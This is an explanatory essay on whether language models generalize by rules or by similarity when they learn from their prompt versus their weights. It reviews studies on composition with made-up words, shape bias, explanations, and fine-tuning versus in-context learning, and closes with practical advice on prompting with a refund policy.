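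The experiments fit the hypothesis but do not establish it. Training on rule-based sequences made small transformers use rules in context, but those sequences had the same form as the test, so this shows that suitable data can have this effect, not that ordinary text does. Adding more layers, attention heads or classes did not make the small transformers more rule-based. The researchers thought that they might not have reached the necessary scale, or that scale might help only with the right kind of data. They did not train transformers of several sizes on data with more and less rule-like structure, which would have tested the second idea. The language-model evidence comes from a short workshop paper that tested three sizes of model from one family on a task with two features.

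Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, tested a similar idea with made-up words. A typical prompt defines the endings "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. It gives three of the four combinations, and the model has to supply the fourth, "big many wug". Combining the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying from the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 language models, eight clearly preferred the combined form, six preferred the copied form and three were in between.

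Training snapshots of OLMo-2-7B, one of these models, show that it began to pick the right form more often than chance after about 1.5 trillion tokens, so the ability can emerge during large-scale pretraining. Yang and colleagues also trained a smaller model on another billion tokens of natural text in which passages defined a term and later used it, but this helped no more than ordinary text did. Artificial documents with definitions of endings followed by questions that required them did teach the model to produce the missing form. Natural text may still work slowly, since a billion tokens is less than a thousandth of what OLMo-2-7B needed. But the results suggest that practice in applying definitions matters more than exposure to them. The rule-based sequences also gave the small transformers such practice.

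The number game provides similar evidence about how language models use a prompt. In this task, players see a few example numbers and judge which others belong with them. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) found in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* that language models relied more on mathematical rules, whereas people moved flexibly between rules and similarity.

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues did not measure how their large language models generalized from weights, because that would have required control over the training data and expensive retraining. It is therefore unknown whether the 70-billion-weight model, like the small transformers, generalized in a more rule-based way from its weights than from its context.

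Later work on fine-tuning gives reason to doubt it. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 to add two numbers between 0 and 99. It reached 100% accuracy when they held out sums at random, but when they held out a block of 441 neighbouring sums from about 10,000, accuracy inside the block dropped sharply. A model that had learned the rule for addition should have stayed accurate there, so GPT-2 seems to have relied on nearby sums. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found that models often generalized more flexibly from context than from fine-tuning. Neither study used the partial exposure test, and fine-tuning may differ from the original training.

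### Why the findings about weights conflict

The film-review and face networks leaned toward exemplars when they learned through their weights, while the small transformers always used rules. Neither paper tested a transformer and an older network on the same stimuli, so the reasons for the difference have to be inferred.

The network design may be part of the explanation. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained transformers and recurrent networks on strings of bits whose label depended on only a few positions. Even when some training labels were wrong, the transformers found the relevant positions and generalized almost perfectly, whereas the recurrent networks fitted the errors and did badly on new strings. A tendency to ignore irrelevant inputs would also favour a one-feature rule in the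 partial exposure test. But that test has only two features, so these results are only weak evidence about it.

The stimuli probably matter as well. The two features in the transformers' stimuli were equally easy to learn, whereas sentiment is much harder to detect than the word "film". But the networks that classified points on a plane also had two equally easy features and still showed some exemplar tendency.

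Tasks also differ in whether they let a model ignore a feature. *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) used coloured animals on a grid, where colour determined the horizontal position and the animal determined the vertical one. Networks that learned nine of the 25 combinations through their weights failed on the other 16. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did well on the new combinations when the nine examples were in the prompt. Rules therefore came from context and not from weights, the reverse of the pattern in the small transformers. The networks learning through their weights probably failed because this task requires combining two rules, while a model can pass the partial exposure test by ignoring half of each stimulus.

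Transformers can learn harder rules through their weights if training supplies the right evidence. In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained small transformers to predict rows of black and white cells that changed step by step. Each cell's next colour depended on whether the cell and its two neighbours included an odd or even number of black cells. Gray never showed the models the outcome for one of the eight possible patterns. Changing any single cell in a pattern reverses the outcome, so copying the outcome of the most similar patterns gives the wrong answer. Some of the models still worked out the missing outcome, but only when they had to predict several steps ahead, because a mistake on the hidden pattern then caused visible errors in later steps. The partial exposure test provides no such indirect evidence about BX, so the small transformers' consistent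 choice of the rule reflects an inductive bias.

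## What changes how language models generalize from a prompt

The partial exposure test gives a model bare examples in a fixed form. In practice, users choose whether to describe an object or show a picture of it, and whether to explain an example. These choices and the model's earlier training both affect how it generalizes.

### Pictures, words and word order

Allen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2025), in *The In-Context Inductive Biases of Vision-Language Models Differ Across Modalities*, tested three models that accept both pictures and text: versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o. They took new photographs of toy blocks in ten shapes and four colours, so the models could not have seen the pictures in training. They also described the same blocks in words.

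The models did three tasks. In one, they saw three blocks of the same colour and shape with a made-up name, and judged whether the name also applied to a block that matched only in colour or only in shape. Another was the cue-conflict test, for example with a green cube called a "dax", a yellow sphere called a "fep" and a yellow cube to name. In the last task, the models picked the odd one out from a set in which one block had a different colour and another had a different shape. None of the tasks has a right answer, so the choices show which feature a model prefers:

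shape bias = share of choices based on shape − share based on colour

A model that goes by shape 70% of the time and by colour 30% of the time scores 0.4.

On average the models moderately preferred shape, as people do, and the preference was usually stronger for photographs than for text. All three models showed this difference in the two naming tasks, but only Gemini showed it in the odd-one-out task. In that task, Claude had a stronger shape bias for text, and GPT-4o leaned the same way, but its difference was not statistically significant. Gemini's pattern reversed when the set contained only three blocks, and the researchers could not explain why.

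The models also relied more on shape when the text named it first, as in "an object that has shape cube and color red", than when it named colour first, except in the single-name task, where Claude and GPT-4o refused to extend the name to any new block described in words. Allen and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the models may be picking up a convention of human language. Speakers tend to mention what is relevant, so the first feature in a description may seem the most important, whereas a photograph shows every feature, relevant or not.

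The language model that Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues tested in 2022 preferred colour. Putting shape before colour in the prompts made no important difference, so the usual English word order, as in "red cube", doesn't seem to explain the preference. The 2022 model had learned only from text and differs from the later models in many other ways, so the two studies can't show why the preference changed. They do show that a preference for one feature in one model, or with one kind of example, may not hold for another.

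### Explaining the examples

*Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), with Andrew Lampinen as first author and Dasgupta as second, tested prompts in which an explanation followed the answer to each solved example. According to *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024), these explanations could improve performance more than instructions or other controls did. A model that follows the format of such examples answers before it explains anything, so it can't use its explanation to work out the answer. The explanations in the prompt more likely help the model learn from the examples, by narrowing down the patterns they might illustrate.

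In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) studied whether a system that has only observed other people's experiments can then run its own. They deliberately left the examples incomplete.

For language models, the researchers turned this into a game. One dimension (colour, shape or texture) is secretly correct, and the player earns a reward for choosing an object that is unique in that dimension. In each of three practice rounds, the player sees three identical objects, changes one feature of one object, chooses that object and learns whether it earns a reward. If changing the colour earns no reward but changing the shape earns one, shape is the correct dimension. In the final round, one object has a unique colour, another a unique shape and the third a unique texture, and the player has to choose the right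 one.

The researchers gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, four complete games as examples. The correct dimension in these games was always one of two, such as colour and shape. The researchers then tested the model on a game where the third dimension, texture in this case, was correct. The examples fit both "use whatever dimension the experiments reveal" and "choose by colour or shape", but only the first rule works in the new game.

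Without explanations, Chinchilla had some success in new games with the familiar dimensions but did not generalize to the third dimension. It did generalize when the examples included explanations, such as "The rewarding dimension must not be color", and a line of reasoning before the final choice. In the test game, the model wrote its own explanations and reasoning in the same places. Explanations or reasoning alone helped substantially, but results were most reliable with both. The model also scored far above chance when the final round contained an unexpected fourth object.

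These results depended on a carefully chosen prompt. For each condition, the researchers tried ten sets of examples on 20 games with the familiar dimensions and kept the best set. The example games also had to include all three experiments, always in the order colour, shape, texture. When the experiments in the examples stopped as soon as the correct dimension was found, the model did much worse on texture. Those examples never included a texture experiment or more than one failed experiment.

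Explanations can also affect what a system learns in its weights. In the same paper, the researchers trained small agents to imitate a player whose rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. When the features later pointed to different objects, agents that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

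Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found less consistent benefits from explanations in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, a later study without Dasgupta. They gave four language models six solved examples per prompt, with and without explanations. Explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini raised average accuracy from 67.1% to 91.6% on logical expressions and from 58.7% to 81.4% on recognizing sarcasm, but lowered it from 72.4% to 60.8% on judging how two sentences are logically related. On school mathematics, the best explanations raised accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%, but the models reached 80.9% without examples when asked to reason step by step.

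Step-by-step reasoning without examples also did well on logic (80.6%) and sarcasm (75.2%), so part of the gain on those tasks may come from prompting the models to reason. The content of the explanations also mattered, since average accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points, depending on who or what wrote the explanations, when Dhaini and colleagues attached them to the wrong examples from the same benchmark. Explanations are therefore worth trying, but their effect needs checking on each task.

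### Copying an example or applying definitions

An explanation or definition is useful only if the model can apply it. The made-up language of Yang and colleagues (Dasgupta is not an author) tests this directly. Besides defining the four endings, the prompt gives three examples:

- small one gib = gib-il-um
- small many vok = vok-il-nak
- big one zud = zud-or-um

For "big many wug", the definitions give "wug-or-nak" and copying the "big one" example gives "wug-or-um". Yang and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model assigned to these two answers:

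copying share = P(copied form) / (P(copied form) + P(correct form))

They classed models as copying when this share was at least 70% and as combining when it was at most 30%. The full scores show how size and training interact:

| Model family | Weights (billions) | Copying share, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.4, 1.4, 2.8, 6.9, 12 | 91%, 75%, 73%, 83%, 80% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7 | 86%, 49%, 10%, 2% |
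| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 | 50%, 9%, 1%, 0% |
| OLMo-2 | 1, 7, 13 | 58%, 21%, 16% |
| Gemma-3 | 4 | 9% |

Size alone doesn't determine the result. Pythia-12B usually preferred the copied form, while Qwen3-1.7B, about a seventh of its size, preferred the correct one. Within the Qwen and OLMo families, larger models copied less. This fits the 2022 finding, also from a single family, that rule use increased with size. The trend doesn't hold for the Pythia models, so the 2022 result is better read as an effect of size under suitable training than as a general law.

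The amount of training may explain part of the difference. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, and OLMo-2-7B still preferred copying at that point in its own training. But more text is not always enough, because a related model, OLMoE, still preferred copying after 5 trillion tokens.

OLMo-2-7B learned the task in stages. To see what determined its answers, Yang and colleagues blocked its attention to selected parts of the prompt. Early in training, blocking the "-um" in the "big one" example changed the model's preference more than blocking the word "many" in the question. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, this reversed. By then the model could usually supply each ending separately, but it did not pick the correct combination more often than chance until much later, so a test that counted only correct answers would have missed the reversal. The model needed about 3.6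 trillion tokens to write the full form unaided in 15% of cases.

Direct practice worked much faster. Yang and colleagues continued training SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that usually copied, on text that was 3% their artificial documents of definitions and questions. After 50 million tokens, the model's rate of copying had fallen from 82% to nearly zero, and it wrote the correct form in 56% of cases. In a smaller model, the training worked about as well when the documents had already shown every combination needed to answer their questions. Models therefore seem to benefit from practice in looking up definitions to answer a question, rather than in producing combinations missing from the examples.

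In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the same model on exercises that each contained a definition of a label or term and a question about it. The model got better at sorting texts into categories with made-up names, by 17.6 percentage points on one dataset, but its results on the endings did not improve. A model can thus learn to apply one kind of definition in its prompt without becoming more rule-based in general.

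The comparison with the partial exposure test is also limited because the definitions in this task fix the correct answer, so "wug-or-um" is a mistake. The partial exposure prompt contains only examples, which makes generalizing by similarity defensible. A lower copying share may mean that a model has become better at following definitions, without any change in what it does when the prompt leaves the answer open.

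### The same facts in the prompt or in the weights

Users can also fine-tune a model on information instead of putting it in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues compared the two options in a 2025 study that Dasgupta did not co-author. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then asked it questions that required more than repeating them.

Some questions reversed a fact the model had learned, such as that Daphne Barrington directed a film called "A Journey Through Time", and asked it to choose the director's name from four options. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, far worse than guessing, because it chose names that had appeared as answers during training. The low score therefore reflects this preference for familiar answers as well as a failure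 to reverse the fact.

The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller on other reversals, such as those of made-up comparisons like "femp are more dangerous than glon". Fine-tuning also did better than chance when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge and could support one another. For example, if a model has learned that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the second fact can help it infer that an eagle is a bird.

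For syllogisms, the model might learn that all glon are yomp and all troff are glon, and have to conclude that all troff are yomp. Fine-tuning gave results somewhat above chance, but putting the facts in the prompt worked much better. In the hardest questions, the model knew only which larger group a category belonged to and had to infer everything else about the category from that group. On these questions, the prompt had almost no advantage over fine-tuning.

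Lampinen and colleagues then combined in-context learning with fine-tuning. They had a language model read the facts in its context and write rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions, which they added to the fine-tuning data. This improved fine-tuning on all the main datasets, and often worked better than putting the original facts in the prompt. The added text stated directly what the original facts only implied, without adding new information about the invented world. The main experiments used a single model, so the size of these effects may differ in other models.

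After fine-tuning, a model may fail to answer a question even when its weights contain the fact. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports that how a model retrieves a new fact depends partly on the kinds of requests it learned to answer earlier. A model may therefore answer one form of a question but fail on another.

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, reached a different result with artificial languages. Dasgupta is not an author of this study either. The researchers wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, and gave 18 models example strings through fine-tuning or in the prompt. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to new valid strings than to strings with one error. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

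Every model fine-tuned on enough examples, such as 512, scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 to 0.78 across model families. Fine-tuning also did better in most models when both methods had the same number of examples, though prompting came close in a few. When the researchers changed the grammar after the model had learned it, the two methods did about equally well, and both worked only for the grammar most similar to the original.

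Ghosh and colleagues also compared the inductive biases of the two methods by checking whether the same strings were easy or difficult for both. The results were more similar when the model had seen few examples, and less similar as it learned the language better. This suggests that the difference between learning from context and from weights can change, even within one model.

The results of the two comparisons are compatible because the tasks differ. New strings from the same grammar resemble the training strings, and fine-tuning works well for learning such patterns from many examples. A reversed fact or a syllogism requires a conclusion that no training sentence states. The prompt probably helps there because pretraining trains the model to draw conclusions from text in its context, which helps little with strings of arbitrary symbols.

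### Why rules can still come from weights

Training on a large amount of text may make a model more rule-based in context. Gemini had been trained this way before the 2025 experiment, whereas the small transformers of Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues had seen only lists of numbers and labels. This difference may explain why the 2025 results seem to contradict those from the small transformers, which used rules when they learned through their weights and similarity when they learned from context.

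Learning in the weights also differed. The small transformers learned the labels from scratch and had nothing else to store, while fine-tuning made a few hundred updates to a model whose weights already held much other knowledge.

"Generalization" means different things in these experiments. To classify a blue triangle by colour, a model has to ignore its shape, and the question has the same form as the training examples, with an object followed by its label. To name the director of a film after learning only "Daphne Barrington directed it", a model has to use the fact in the opposite direction. A model could ignore irrelevant features perfectly and still fail at this. Neither result shows that putting information in the prompt or in the weights is better for every kind of generalization.

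### Choosing where to put information

If a company wants a model to apply a short refund policy, the prompt is usually the safer place for it, especially when staff will ask questions that the text doesn't answer directly. For instance, the policy might list the rules for each product, while an employee asks which products have a 30-day limit. The prompt should also give the reasons for any past decisions it includes. If every rejected claim was both late and missing a receipt, the decisions alone don't show which problem led to the rejections.

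Fine-tuning makes more sense when the company has thousands of past claims and expects new ones to be similar. It costs more at the start, but the company then doesn't pay to process the same long prompt with every claim. Before fine-tuning, the company could give a model the policy in its prompt, have it write out the policy's consequences, including answers to reversed questions, and add the correct ones to the training data.

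With either method, a late claim with a receipt and an on-time claim without one would be better tests than routine claims.
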